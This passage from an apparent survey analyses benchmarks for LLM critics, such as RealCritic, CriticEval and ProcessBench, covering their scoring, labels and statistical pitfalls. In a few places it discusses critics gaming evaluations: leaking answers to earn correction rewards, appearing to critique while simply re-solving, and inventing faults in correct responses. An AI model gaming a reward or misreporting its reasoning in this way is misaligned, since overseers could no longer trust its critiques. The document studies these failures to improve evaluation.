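On the full benchmark, detection averaged 51.5%. Two Llama 3.1 models from 2024 pulled this down with rates of 22.7% and 19.1%, while the other nine, including GPT-5.5 at 59.6%, all scored between 53.8% and 60.0%. Chen and colleagues multiply the detection rate by the harmonic mean of two grades, one for locating the flaw and one for handling it. With D as the detection rate and L and H as the grades, both between 0 and 1, the formula is

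score = D × 2LH / (L + H)

GPT-5.5 scored 0.92 for locating flaws and 0.83 for handling them, which gives 0.52 overall. As in MMPCBench, most of the loss came from flaws the answer never mentioned.

| Kind of flaw | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| The request lacks necessary details | 10.0% |
| The request contradicts itself or the record | 62.9% |
| The request goes beyond what the system can or should do | 67.2% |
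| The record can't confirm what the request requires | 76.8% |

The 10.0% is open to dispute. Some of these requests leave out a detail the user could have given, so several items fit. Many people would accept a sensible suggestion and then say what they wanted changed, but the scoring counts a suggestion without an objection as a miss. Two annotators agreed with the judge models on 82.6% of 500 answers, which supports the grading but doesn't settle whether a vague request is a flaw an assistant has to point out.

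Models also missed some flaws that they could find in a shorter record. When Chen and colleagues reduced the records for 400 requests to the fields needed to recognize the flaw, the average score rose by 0.14. To separate a model's ability to find a flaw from its tendency to mention it, researchers could present the same flawed question twice, once as it stands and once with a request to check it for errors.

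## Judging a critique by the correction it produces

Tang and colleagues grade a critique by whether it leads to a right answer. In one of their examples, a model has to work out how many lawns three people can mow together in two hours. Dennis and Edward each take 48 minutes per lawn, and Shawn takes 24. The model gets 2.5 lawns each for Dennis and Edward, rounds both down to 2, adds Shawn's 5 and answers 9. Its critique of this solution is that the half-mown lawns count too, because the three people work together, and it corrects the answer to 10.

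Their benchmark, RealCritic (January 2025), gives the model credit for the 10, and nobody has to grade the objection. Rationale consistency requires a list of human reasons for every item, but this method requires only the right answer. The argument for it has three premises:

- A critique exists to improve a response, so its value lies in the improvement.
- In mathematics and programming, a program can check whether the improved response is right.
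- Good critiques lead to right corrections and poor ones don't, so the success of the correction measures the quality of the critique.

The claim about a critique's purpose suits a model that revises its own drafts, but it suits oversight less well, because there the explanation matters even if nobody corrects the response. The link between critique and correction is also open to doubt, since a model may reach the right answer without a good critique or get it wrong despite a good one.

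### Right verdicts with poor critiques

Tang and colleagues judged critiques by the corrections they produced because they distrusted verdicts. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique the stored solutions to 100 mathematics problems from Lin and colleagues' benchmark. Graduate students in science and engineering then judged the critiques.

| Critique | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
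| Good | 55.3% | 14.6% | 69.9% |
| Poor | 26.0% | 4.1% | 30.1% |
| Total | 81.3% | 18.7% | 100% |

A benchmark that checks only verdicts would pass 81.3% of these critiques. This includes poor critiques that make up 26.0% of the total, so 32% of the critiques that pass are poor. It would also pass 86% of all poor critiques. The paper puts the share of poor critiques that pass at about 30%, but that is the share of all critiques that were poor.

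Critiques with wrong verdicts were rated good more often (78%) than those with right verdicts (68%) because of how quality was defined. A critique with a right verdict was poor if it missed the real error in a wrong solution or alleged an error in a correct one. A critique with a wrong verdict was poor only if its analysis contradicted that verdict, so one that consistently argued against a correct solution counted as good. If every critique with a wrong verdict were counted as poor, 44.7% of all critiques would be poor, and 58% of those would still pass because their verdicts were right. The share of right-verdict critiques that were poor would remain 32%.

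The percentages exactly fit a sample of 123 critiques, with 100 right verdicts and 23 wrong ones, but don't fit a sample of 100. The 32% is therefore a rough estimate for one model on one kind of problem.

### How RealCritic works

RealCritic has 2,093 items from eight datasets. Five contain mathematics, from school problems to olympiad questions, and three contain multiple-choice questions, mainly on science. About half of the benchmark's solutions are correct. Tang and colleagues took each wrong solution from the strongest model that had failed the question, because its reasoning usually gives a critic more to examine. They took each correct solution from the weakest model that had succeeded, because its steps are more likely to contain flaws.

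The critic writes a critique and a correction in one output, and only the final answer counts:

score = (1/N) × Σ c

Here N is the number of questions, and c is 1 if the corrected answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The benchmark has three modes.

- In self-critique, the model answers the question and then critiques and corrects its own answer.
- In cross-critique, it receives a stored solution from another model.
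- In iterative critique, it repeats either task over several rounds. After each round, the prompt asks whether it is sure and demands a fresh analysis.

The table gives average accuracy for the six critics, all released in 2024. Tang and colleagues averaged the changes across the datasets, so some of these changes differ slightly from the rounded totals.

| Critic | Direct answers | After self-critique | Change | After cross-critique |
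|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | +3.3 | 65.6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | −1.8 | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | −2.9 | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | −4.3 | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | −4.6 | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | −5.1 | 58.7% |

Only o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, improved its own answers. Its gain depends on two datasets where its first answers were unusually poor. On ARC, a set of science questions, its accuracy rose from 68.1% to 87.5%, but the other models scored at least 86.7% on their first try. On College Math, its accuracy rose from 20.1% to 44.1%, while the others started between 40.1% and 46.2%. On the other six datasets, self-critique lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.9 points.

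All six models lost accuracy on the other two multiple-choice sets, GPQA and MMLU-STEM. The largest drop was on MMLU-STEM, where Qwen2.5-72B-Math fell from 86.3% to 50.7%. In the iterative mode, Llama, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-72B-Math got worse with each round, while o1-mini kept its gains. Repeatedly asking a model whether it is sure may push it to abandon correct answers.

Self-critique and cross-critique scores aren't directly comparable, because a model's own errors come from questions it has already failed. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023), GPT-4 corrected 8.0% of its own wrong solutions to competition problems, but 37.5% of those by the weaker LLaMA-2-70B. Some of this gap probably arises because the problems GPT-4 failed were harder, rather than because it is worse at recognizing its own mistakes.

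### Solving the problem again

In cross-critique, all six models beat 50%, roughly what a model would score by returning every solution unchanged. But a model could also beat this baseline by ignoring the solutions and solving the problems itself. Qwen2.5-72B would have scored about 64% this way, more than the 57.2% it reached by critiquing. Only o1-mini and Mistral Large did better by critiquing a solution than by solving the problem from scratch.

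Tang and colleagues tried to prevent this shortcut. They prompt the critic to examine the solution step by step, give the number of the first wrong step, keep everything before it and continue from there. They also wrote a check that uses another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to detect critics that solve the problem before critiquing the solution, or that identify an error and then work around it. Human reviewers found that 98% of 100 outputs followed the rules, so they left the check out of the standard procedure.

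This shows that critics nearly always produce text in the required form, but it can't show that the critique caused the correction. A model might see the right answer while reading the problem and write a plausible critique afterwards. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) provides some evidence that models can correct errors without a written critique. When researchers inserted mistakes into models' reasoning, the models sometimes reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake.

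When a solution's answer is already right, a critic can pass the item simply by approving the solution. Tang and colleagues give the example of a small model counting the decimal places of 1/2¹⁰. It gives the right answer, 10, but its explanation makes no sense. A critic that exposed the faulty explanation and one that praised it would both score 1, as long as they kept the answer 10.

A separate test uses only wrong solutions, which removes this easy credit. Llama 3.1 70B corrected 85.3% of the wrong solutions on GSM8K but only 18.4% on Minerva Math, a harder set. It solved only 33.7% of the Minerva problems by itself, so the low score may reflect weak mathematical ability as much as weak critique.

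### What a critique adds to another attempt

Researchers can measure what a critique contributes by comparing a second attempt made with it to one made without it. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 13 open models in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*. One model answers a problem, and another model gives feedback after each wrong answer, for up to ten attempts. A program ends the run at the first right answer. The table shows the share of problems solved by the end of the run.

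| Task | Retrying without feedback | With the model's own feedback | With feedback from the best critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Codeforces (programming) | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

On Omni-MATH, retrying alone added 20.7 points to the models' first-attempt accuracy, more than half of the 36.9 points they gained with the best feedback. The models' own feedback usually added little further improvement. External feedback helped more, although the last column somewhat overstates the gain because Cupiał and colleagues used the results to pick the best critic for each model.

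*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023) found no benefit from the content of criticism. GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. Its results improved when a reliable program checked its answers, but it did just as well when it produced several answers and the program picked a correct one.

Newer results are more favourable to critiques. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding an explicit critique step raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, from 55.6% to 58.0% on one mathematics test. On the harder AIME25, accuracy rose from 0% to 6.67%, which is only two of 30 problems. *ToolRM* (2025) compares critics for tool calls, the requests that a model sends to outside programs. A specially trained critic raised accuracy by 11.4 points compared with no critic, but by only 2.0 points compared with using the same model as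 a critic without the special training. Most of the gain came from having a critic at all, so a benchmark that reported only the 11.4-point gain would exaggerate the value of the training.

### Scoring the diagnosis as well

*CriticTool* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also tests critiques of tool calls, and scores the diagnosis and the correction separately. The critic sees the first steps of a task, the last of which may contain an error, such as an unsuitable tool, a tool that doesn't exist or wrong parameters. The critic has to say whether there is an error, name its type and make the correct call. The benchmark compares that call with a stored correct one. Some items contain no error, so a critic can't do well by flagging everything.

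In other items the outside program fails, for example because the connection times out. The critic should then retry a limited number of times before moving on to the next part of the task or asking the user for guidance. The benchmark has 1,490 basic items and 1,250 harder versions, which add complications such as long irrelevant conversations, unnecessary tools and badly written requests.

GPT-4o had the highest overall score of the 14 models tested, 69.01 out of 100. Diagnosis contributes 20% of this score and correction 30%. The other half concerns failures of the outside program, so the overall score only partly measures how well a model finds and fixes its own errors.

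The separate scores are more informative. Llama 3 8B named the right type of error only 29.2% of the time but chose the right tool for the correction 73.8% of the time. These rates may not cover exactly the same items, but Huang and colleagues also saw models correct an error without identifying it, especially when the original call used the wrong tool and produced no error message. RealCritic would give such a correction full credit.

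### Changing the feedback but not the corrector

The link between critique and correction is easier to test when the same model makes all the corrections. Lan and colleagues gave two models feedback from three sources on the same responses. The last column shows the judge model's scores out of 10.

| Corrector | Source of feedback | Mathematics and code corrected | Mark for other corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
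| InternLM2-20B | Llama 2 70B | 7.15% | 5.71 |
| InternLM2-20B | Itself | 10.33% | 5.80 |
| InternLM2-20B | Human-annotated references | 50.50% | 7.48 |
| Llama 2 70B | Itself | 5.33% | 5.54 |
| Llama 2 70B | InternLM2-20B | 12.47% | 6.32 |
| Llama 2 70B | Human-annotated references | 42.34% | 7.11 |

The judge model gave InternLM2's feedback higher marks than Llama's, and both correctors did better with it. This agreement supports both the judge model's marks and the use of corrections to measure critiques. But the improvement was sometimes tiny, as on the open-ended subjects, where InternLM2's corrections scored 0.09 points higher with its own feedback than with Llama's.

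The jump with the human-annotated references is harder to interpret, because GPT-4 had the known answers when it drafted the references for mathematics and programming. If a reference reveals the answer, the corrector only has to copy it. But the references also helped on open-ended subjects, where GPT-4 had no such answers, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the whole jump.

Averaged over all the models Lan and colleagues tested, 43.66% of corrections to mathematics and code passed when the corrector was given reference feedback, 14.44% when it had no feedback and 13.01% when it had its own. On these subjects, the models' own feedback was no better than none.

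### Good critiques and weak correctors

A failed correction doesn't prove that the critique was poor, because the corrector may be unable to use it. Lin and colleagues' results show how much the outcome depends on the corrector. When the models revised only the wrong responses, average accuracy across the 15 models rose from 46.46% to 55.06%, and GPT-4's rose from 69.96% to 74.80%. Since 48.37% of the responses were already right, the average model fixed only about 13% of the wrong ones and GPT-4 about half, even though the wrong responses had already been identified for them.

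Better feedback doesn't remove this limit. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), a model that had nearly complete solutions wrote feedback for other models, but they still failed to use all of it. The researchers ruled out overconfidence and familiarity with the data as explanations.

Cupiał and colleagues estimated how much the critic and the corrector each matter by pairing every model with every other. Depending on the task, the choice of corrector explained 77.1% to 96.5% of the variation in improvement, while the choice of critic explained 1.3% to 12.4%. The correctors ranged from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, and this wide range probably increased their share. For any one corrector, the choice of critic could still make a substantial difference.

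These results are a problem for RealCritic, where each critic writes its own correction and the score combines the ability to explain errors with the ability to solve problems. A benchmark could instead send every critique to the same corrector, or to several of different strengths. Rankings might then change, because these are different skills. When Cupiał and colleagues compared pairs of critics, the critic that solved fewer problems itself gave more useful help in 29% to 41% of comparisons.

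### Feedback that gives away the answer

Using a separate corrector creates another risk, because a critic can succeed by revealing the answer. In Cupiał and colleagues' tests on language puzzles, giving critics the answers raised the share of problems solved from 19.5% to 46.3%. The critics were told not to reveal the answers, and a judge model found leaks in no more than 5% of the feedback it checked. It checked feedback for only one corrector and two of the four tasks.

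*In-Place Feedback* (2025) goes further and masks any passage that reveals the answer. This would hide "the answer is 10" in a critique of the lawns problem, but a hint such as "you are one lawn short" would be just as useful to a corrector that had answered 9. A stricter filter might remove that hint too, but it could also remove legitimate advice about where the calculation went wrong.

Withholding the answer from the critic doesn't fully prevent the critique from giving it away, because a strong critic can work it out. *RefCritic* (2025) trains a critic with rewards for both correct verdicts and feedback that leads to successful corrections. Without a safeguard, such a reward could teach a critic to solve the problem and pass on the answer instead of explaining the error.

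### Corrections that no program can check

An essay or a recipe usually has no single right answer to compare with the correction. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses checklists instead. Its 1,000 problems include law exam questions, essays and mathematics, and each problem has about ten yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 decides whether a response meets each one. Experts reviewed 854 of the criteria and considered 96.1% of those appropriate.

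A response passes only if it meets every criterion. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to find its own faults, it passed 29.5% of the problems on its first attempt and 31.3% by its fifth. It reached 75.8% when given the full checklist without being told which criteria it had failed, and 94.7% when the feedback named them. With that feedback, Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4%.

Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often fix a fault but struggle to recognize what needs fixing. However, the higher scores partly result from the design, because the feedback specifies exactly what the judge will look for. The model still has to write the missing argument.

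Checklists can also show whether a critique makes an answer worse. *CriticGen* (2026) uses a judgement on each criterion to classify revised answers as improved, unchanged or degraded. The trained critic's revisions improved 73.17% of cases and made 6.72% worse. Mistral-7B's improved 56.71% but made 27.42% worse, which the improvement rate alone would not show.

Grading critiques by the corrections they produce may favour different critiques than grading them with a judge model. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) compares critics trained on the revisions their critiques produced with critics trained on a model's preferences between critiques. The revision-trained critics gave more specific, usable suggestions. The preference-trained critics often wrote fuller analyses with vaguer advice, which a judge might rate highly for thoroughness but a corrector might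 find hard to use.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses both kinds of evidence for open-ended writing. A judge model rates whether the critique is specific, faithful to the response and focused on the most important problems. A judge separately checks whether the revision followed the critique. This makes it possible to distinguish a good critique that the corrector ignored from a poor one that it followed, but the result again depends on how well a judge model assesses critiques.

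## Grading the responses: two levels, four levels or none

However a benchmark grades critiques, a critic's results also depend on the responses it has to critique. Most people would notice that advice on cooking snails never gets to the cooking, but they could easily miss that a program fails on an empty list. If a benchmark doesn't record how good its responses are, researchers can't tell whether a critic with a good average finds only gross errors.

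An average can also hide differences between critics. In Lan and colleagues' 2024 results, Auto-J and UltraCM averaged 4.21 and 4.12 out of 10 for feedback, but Auto-J scored higher on high-quality responses (4.24 to 3.07) and UltraCM scored higher on correct responses (4.84 to 3.10).

### What the labels record

| Benchmark | Response-quality label | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Shepherd's test set, Auto-J, MetaCritique | None | |
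| CriticBench (Luo and colleagues) | Correct or wrong | A program compares answers or runs tests |
| CriticBench (Lin and colleagues) | Correct or wrong | A program and GPT-4 check the answer, and people settle disagreements |
| CriticEval | Low, medium, high or correct | GPT-4 scores the responses and people adjust the scores |
| MM-CRITIC | A score from 0 to 10, and correct or wrong | GPT-4o judges the response with the answer at hand |

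Researchers can still compare critics on the unlabelled test sets, but they would have to grade the responses themselves to split the results by response quality.

With two levels, a tiny slip and complete nonsense are both labelled "wrong". The label can also be mistaken. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, a function has to report whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given threshold. The response wrongly answers yes when the distance equals the threshold, but it passed the tests, so it is labelled "correct". A critic that noticed the slip and rejected the function would be marked wrong.

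### Selecting convincing wrong answers

Luo and colleagues control how wrong the responses are when selecting them, but don't record it. From a pool of 780,000 responses, they first took one correct and one wrong response per question from each model, which left about 15,000. They looked for what they call convincing wrong answers, which seem plausible and are often partly right.

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and gives the answer *x* 50 times, *y* 40 times and *z* 10 times. If *x* is right, the wrong response has to come from the 40 that answer *y*, the most common wrong answer. Programs are rarely identical, so for programming the wrong response comes from the failed solutions that passed the most tests. If two solutions pass eight of ten tests and two others pass five, the wrong response is one of the first two.

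They also favoured longer responses, because a long correct solution is less likely to be right by luck and a long wrong one is more likely to be convincing. For mathematics, the chance of selection grows exponentially with the number of sentences, so four extra sentences make a solution about seven times as likely to be chosen. They dropped all responses from the two smallest PaLM 2 models, which were very poor.

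The next filter selects questions by their correctness rate, the number of right answers divided by the number of times the most common wrong answer appears. In the example the rate is 50/40, or 1.25, so a mathematics question would stay. If *z* were the right answer, the rate would be 10/50, or 0.2, and the question would be too hard. A question with 90 right answers and five identical wrong ones has a rate of 18 and is too easy. For TruthfulQA the upper limit is about 2.8, twice as high as for mathematics.

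A related measure, the certainty score, doesn't require knowing the right answer:

certainty score = log₂(most common answer / second most common answer)

The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but its published figures fit base 2. In the example the score is log₂(50/40), or 0.32. The razor problem scores only 0.11, so PaLM 2 gave its two most common answers almost equally often. Luo and colleagues had PaLM 2 and ChatGPT check their own answers only on questions with a score below 1, where the most common answer appeared less than twice as often as the next.

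Selecting questions this way makes the benchmark harder. In a test without this filter, PaLM 2 critics judged responses more accurately when the answering model was more certain. However, the three sample items in the paper's appendix all exceed the stated limits, and the one from TruthfulQA has a correctness rate of 16. The samples may come from an earlier version of the data, or the filter may not have worked as described.

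The selection also limits what the scores measure. Because nearly all the wrong responses are meant to be convincing, a critic could score close to 50% here and still catch most of the cruder errors that people meet in practice. To measure that ability, a benchmark needs both poor and good responses, with labels that distinguish them.

### Four grades and the errors behind them

For CriticEval, Lan and colleagues had models of different sizes answer each question. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 7, and people reviewed and adjusted the ratings. The researchers then picked three responses to each question with clearly different scores and labelled them low, medium and high.

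These grades are partly relative. All three responses may be good on an easy question or poor on a hard one. A response graded as high quality can also contain errors. For example, the one that wrongly dates "In the Mood" to the 1920s is graded high, with a score of 5 out of 7.

Annotators also sorted the errors in the responses into three types. Obvious errors are easy to find and correct. Complex errors are hard to correct, whether or not they are easy to find. Subtle errors are hard to find but usually easier to correct than complex ones.

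| Error type | In a translation | In a program | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | Spelling mistake | Syntax error | 74.68% | 29.48% | 20.42% |
| Complex | Wrongly translated negation | Wrong algorithm | 16.46% | 45.51% | 31.69% |
| Subtle | Inaccurately translated idiom | Mishandled edge case | 8.86% | 25.00% | 47.89% |

The percentages are shares of the errors within each grade, so they don't show how many errors a typical response contains. About three quarters of the errors in low-quality responses are obvious, while almost half of those in high-quality responses are subtle. But a fifth of the errors in high-quality responses are also obvious, so a grade is only a rough guide to how hard the errors are to find. Researchers who want to measure that difficulty would do better to use the error types directly.

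The error types can't fully explain the critics' results, because they are defined partly by how hard the errors are to find. If annotators call an error subtle because it is hard to find, we should expect critics to miss it often. The lists of examples reduce this problem, since anyone can check whether a program mishandles an edge case without testing a critic on it.

### Which responses are hardest to critique

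Lan and colleagues conclude that high-quality responses are the hardest to give feedback on. Zeng and colleagues instead found that critics in MM-CRITIC got their lowest marks on medium-quality responses. But medium-quality responses also come last on several of CriticEval's measures:

| CriticEval measure, averaged over models | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark for feedback | 5.14 | 4.76 | 4.66 |
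| Correlation of scores with human scores | 21.93 | 23.10 | 20.62 |
| Mark for correction | 7.17 | 7.08 | 7.15 |
| Corrections that pass | 46.04% | 40.58% | 45.19% |
| Correlation for meta-feedback | 22.73 | 19.78 | 28.84 |

The correction results are consistent with the error types, since medium-quality responses contain the largest share of complex errors, which are the hardest to correct. The two benchmarks' results therefore differ mainly on feedback, where CriticEval's scores for critiques of medium- and high-quality responses are only 0.10 points apart. On CriticEval's development set, a second set of items, the gap is about 0.06 (calculated here from the scores of 25 models).

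The two benchmarks also define "high" differently. In MM-CRITIC, GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 10, and Zeng and colleagues grouped the scores into low (0 to 4), medium (5 to 7) and high (8 to 10). GPT-4o's instructions, however, told it to treat scores up to 3 as low, 4 to 7 as medium, and 8 or 9 as high, and to reserve 10 for correct responses. A 4 therefore meant medium in the instructions but low in the analysis. More importantly, the top band in the analysis mixes correct responses with flawed ones.

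CriticEval keeps correct responses separate, and most critics scored higher on them than on high-quality ones. Across the 33 models in its detailed results, the unweighted average feedback scores are 4.86 on low, 4.53 on medium, 4.49 on high and 4.97 on correct responses. The averages in the previous table are slightly higher, perhaps because they cover a different set of models. Merging high and correct with equal weight gives 4.73, which makes medium the hardest grade, as in MM-CRITIC. Medium remains the hardest as long as correct responses make up more than about 8% of the merged group. The different bands could therefore explain the whole disagreement. Zeng and colleagues could check this by separating the responses that scored 10.

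Which responses are harder to critique also depends on the strength of the critic. All 17 critics in CriticEval with an average feedback mark above 4.2 did worse on high-quality responses than on low-quality ones. Among the 16 weaker critics, 12 did better on high-quality ones. A weak critic may praise almost everything, which lowers its mark less when the response is good. If so, no grade is hardest for every critic, and an average over many models partly reflects how many weak ones the researchers included.

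The labels may also be part of the explanation. People checked CriticEval's scores, whereas GPT-4o alone assigned MM-CRITIC's. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one model could introduce systematic bias. For example, if GPT-4o gives middling scores to responses it can't judge well, the most confusing responses will end up in the medium band.

All nine critics did worst when comparing medium-quality responses with high-quality ones, with accuracies from 47.5% to 71.6%. There are only 76 such pairs, so each figure could be off by about 11 points in either direction, but the finding is fairly convincing because all nine critics show the same pattern. It concerns telling responses of similar quality apart, so it doesn't show that medium-quality responses are hard to critique on their own.

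### Why correlations shrink within a grade

Correlations are an especially poor way to compare grades. Suppose people rank nine responses from 1 to 9, with three in each grade. A critic puts every response in the right grade but reverses the order within each one:

| Grade | Human ranks | Critic's ranks | Correlation within the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | −1 |
| Medium | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 | −1 |
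| High | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 | −1 |
| All nine | 1 to 9 | | 0.8 |

Each grade adds 8 to the sum of squared differences, so the overall Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 24 / 720, or 0.8. Both figures are correct, but they measure different abilities. This critic is good at separating poor responses from good ones but fails at finer distinctions.

The same effect appears in CriticEval, where the average correlation for feedback is much lower within each grade than across all responses. Lan and colleagues were surprised that the correlation was lower for low-quality responses than for medium-quality ones. They attributed this to the models' generous scores for the worst responses, but generosity alone doesn't lower a rank correlation. More likely, nearly all the human scores for these responses are close to 1, which leaves little order for a critic to reproduce.

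The results are strangest for correct responses. GPT-4-turbo's correlation is only 16.84, while that of Baichuan2-13B, a much weaker model, is 57.15. Baichuan2-13B's correlations on the other three grades are all negative, so it seems unlikely to be an excellent judge of correct responses alone. If people gave most of these responses similar scores, a few exceptions could determine the correlation.

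### Why a benchmark needs correct responses

A critic that always finds fault will look skilled on a benchmark where every response is flawed. If the benchmark also includes good responses, such a critic can still score well on some metrics, such as F1 on Lin and colleagues' benchmark, but the problem shows up in its accuracy or its number of false alarms.

False alarms matter more when most responses are correct. Suppose a critic flags every wrong response and also a fifth of the correct ones. If 50 of 100 responses are correct, it raises 50 justified alarms and 10 false ones. If 95 are correct, it raises 5 justified alarms and 19 false ones, so about four in five of its alarms are false. A critic that looks useful on an evenly split benchmark could therefore be a nuisance when used on a model that is usually right.

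For mathematics and programming, Lan and colleagues obtained correct responses by giving GPT-4 the known solution as a hint, and people checked the results. They left correct responses out of the programming task that shows critics what happened when the code ran, because that information would have revealed that the response was correct. For the other subjects, GPT-4 revised its response several times using its own feedback, and the last version was treated as correct. A response made this way, such as a recipe, may still have faults, and a critic that finds one could lose marks.

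| Critic | Low | Medium | High | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 8.39 | 8.08 | 7.86 | 6.07 |
| GLM4 | 8.05 | 7.74 | 7.23 | 6.82 |
| Qwen-Max | 7.51 | 6.80 | 6.04 | 6.24 |
| Claude Instant | 6.49 | 5.76 | 5.29 | 6.17 |
| Auto-J-13B | 4.87 | 4.38 | 4.24 | 3.10 |

GPT-4-turbo ranked first on the three grades of flawed response but only fifth on correct responses. Auto-J also did much worse on correct responses than on any other grade. Both may have invented faults. That would fit the earlier count of failures in GPT-4's feedback, which included calling correct content wrong. The marks alone can't confirm it, because the judge model could also have given low marks to critiques that rightly approved a response but said too little about it. Reporting the share of correct responses that each critic rejects would show whether the critics invented faults.

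Of the 33 critics, 24 scored higher on correct responses than on high-quality ones. Approving a correct response is apparently easier for most critics than finding the one subtle flaw in a high-quality response, but some critics that are good at finding flaws also seem to report flaws in correct responses.

### How the grades age

Luo and colleagues chose questions on which PaLM 2 was uncertain. GPT-4 could already solve 91.3% of the GSM8K problems in 2023 with one attempt each, compared with 80.7% for PaLM 2. If the questions were chosen using a model that almost always finds the right answer, the correctness rates would rise far above the limit and most of the questions would drop out. A critic that can easily solve the razor problem only has to compare its own answer of 25 cents with the response's 75. Its verdict then shows that it can do the arithmetic, but not that it can follow the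 response's reasoning and find the mistake.

CriticEval's grades have the same weakness. For mathematics and programming, it used only questions that some models with 70 billion parameters had failed, and "high" describes the better responses from the models of that time. In 2024, GPT-4-turbo's feedback on both low- and medium-quality responses already averaged more than 8, the mark assigned to the references, so those grades left little room to measure better critics. MM-CRITIC is newer, but its responses come from 12 models with at most 26 billion parameters, so its high-grade responses may not resemble a leading model's output either.

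Another problem is contamination, where a model has seen the test material during training. The benchmarks by Luo and colleagues and by Lan and colleagues both use questions from GSM8K and HumanEval, so a model that has memorized these datasets could gain an advantage on both. Lan and colleagues used the test portions of existing datasets to avoid contamination. This works only if developers keep those portions out of their training data, which is difficult when the questions and answers are public.

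Collecting new responses to the old questions would make the errors harder to find, but a critic that has memorized the answers could still judge the responses correctly. Researchers could estimate how much memorization helps by writing similar new questions and checking whether critics do worse on them. Lower scores would suggest memorization if the new questions are equally difficult.

Luo and colleagues' selection method is automatic, so others could repeat it with new questions and stronger answering models. The new scores wouldn't be comparable with the old ones unless each version kept some items from the previous one. Descriptions of the errors should stay useful longer than grades based on what models found difficult in a particular year. For example, a program that crashes on an empty list has the same fault even if critics improve and more of them find it.

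## Labels that say where the error is

A label such as "wrong" or "low quality" doesn't show whether a critic found the error or only suspected one. Some benchmarks therefore record which step or passage contains the error, and the critic has to point to it. A program can still score the critic's answer, but the critic is much less likely to be right by luck.

Suppose a ten-step solution works out the cost of painting a room. A litre of paint covers 10 square metres, and a 2.5-litre tin costs $20. The first three steps add up the wall areas to get 54 square metres. Step 4 should subtract 4 square metres for the door and window but adds them, which gives 58 instead of 50. Steps 5 to 8 correctly calculate the paint for two coats, the number of tins and the price, but start from the wrong area and arrive at $100. Step 9 miscalculates the 10% discount as $1, and step 10 subtracts it to get $99.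 The right answer is $72.

If annotators mark only steps 4 and 9 as wrong, five critics might score as follows:

| Steps the critic flags | Verdict | First wrong step | F1 over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Step 7 | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| Step 4 | Right | Right | 0.67 |
| Steps 4 to 10 | Right | Right | 0.44 |
| All ten | Right | Wrong | 0.33 |

Four of the five critics give the right verdict, but only two find the first error. A critic that rejects the solution and picks a step at random has a one in ten chance of finding the first error. The score in the last column also penalizes false alarms. The critic that flags steps 4 to 10 finds both errors, but five of its seven flags are false.

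Four benchmarks use such labels. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) labels the first wrong step in solutions to mathematics problems. DeltaBench (He, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*) labels each section of the reasoning that newer models write before they answer, which often runs to thousands of words. *VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) labels each sentence of short answers about images. The fourth is FindTheFlaws, a collection that Recchia and colleagues assembled for research on oversight.

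| Benchmark | Labelled unit | Size | Annotators | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench (December 2024) | First wrong step | 3,400 solutions | Three to five people with doctoral-level mathematics per solution | Harmonic mean of two accuracies |
| VISCO (December 2024) | Every sentence | 1,645 answers with 5,604 sentences | Three computer science students | Geometric mean of three F1 scores |
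| DeltaBench (February 2025) | Every section | 1,236 pieces of reasoning | Three people per item, mostly with master's degrees, plus reviewers | F1 for each item, averaged |
| FindTheFlaws (March 2025) | A step, a sentence or a description of the flaw | 1,366 questions in five datasets | Doctors, lawyers, scientists, programmers and Lojban speakers | F1 for verdicts, and share of flaws identified |

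### The first wrong step

In ProcessBench, the critic has to give the number of the first wrong step in a solution or say that every step is right. One problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° equals cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get 208°, but its third step uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign. The annotators marked that step.

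Zheng and colleagues took problems from four datasets, ranging from school mathematics to olympiads, and had 12 Qwen and Llama models solve them. They calculate the score as

F1 = 2 × W × C / (W + C)

W is the share of wrong solutions in which the critic names exactly the first wrong step, and C is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. This score differs from the F1 that Lin and colleagues use for verdicts. A critic that rejects every solution would score about 68 on their benchmark but 0 on ProcessBench, because C would be 0. A critic that accepts every solution would also score 0 on ProcessBench, because W would be 0.

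The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two accuracies. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted every correct solution to the school problems but located only 15.5% of the errors. Its F1 is 26.8, while the ordinary average would be 57.8. The next table gives results from late 2024 on OlympiadBench, one of the two hardest parts.

| Critic | First error located | Correct solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
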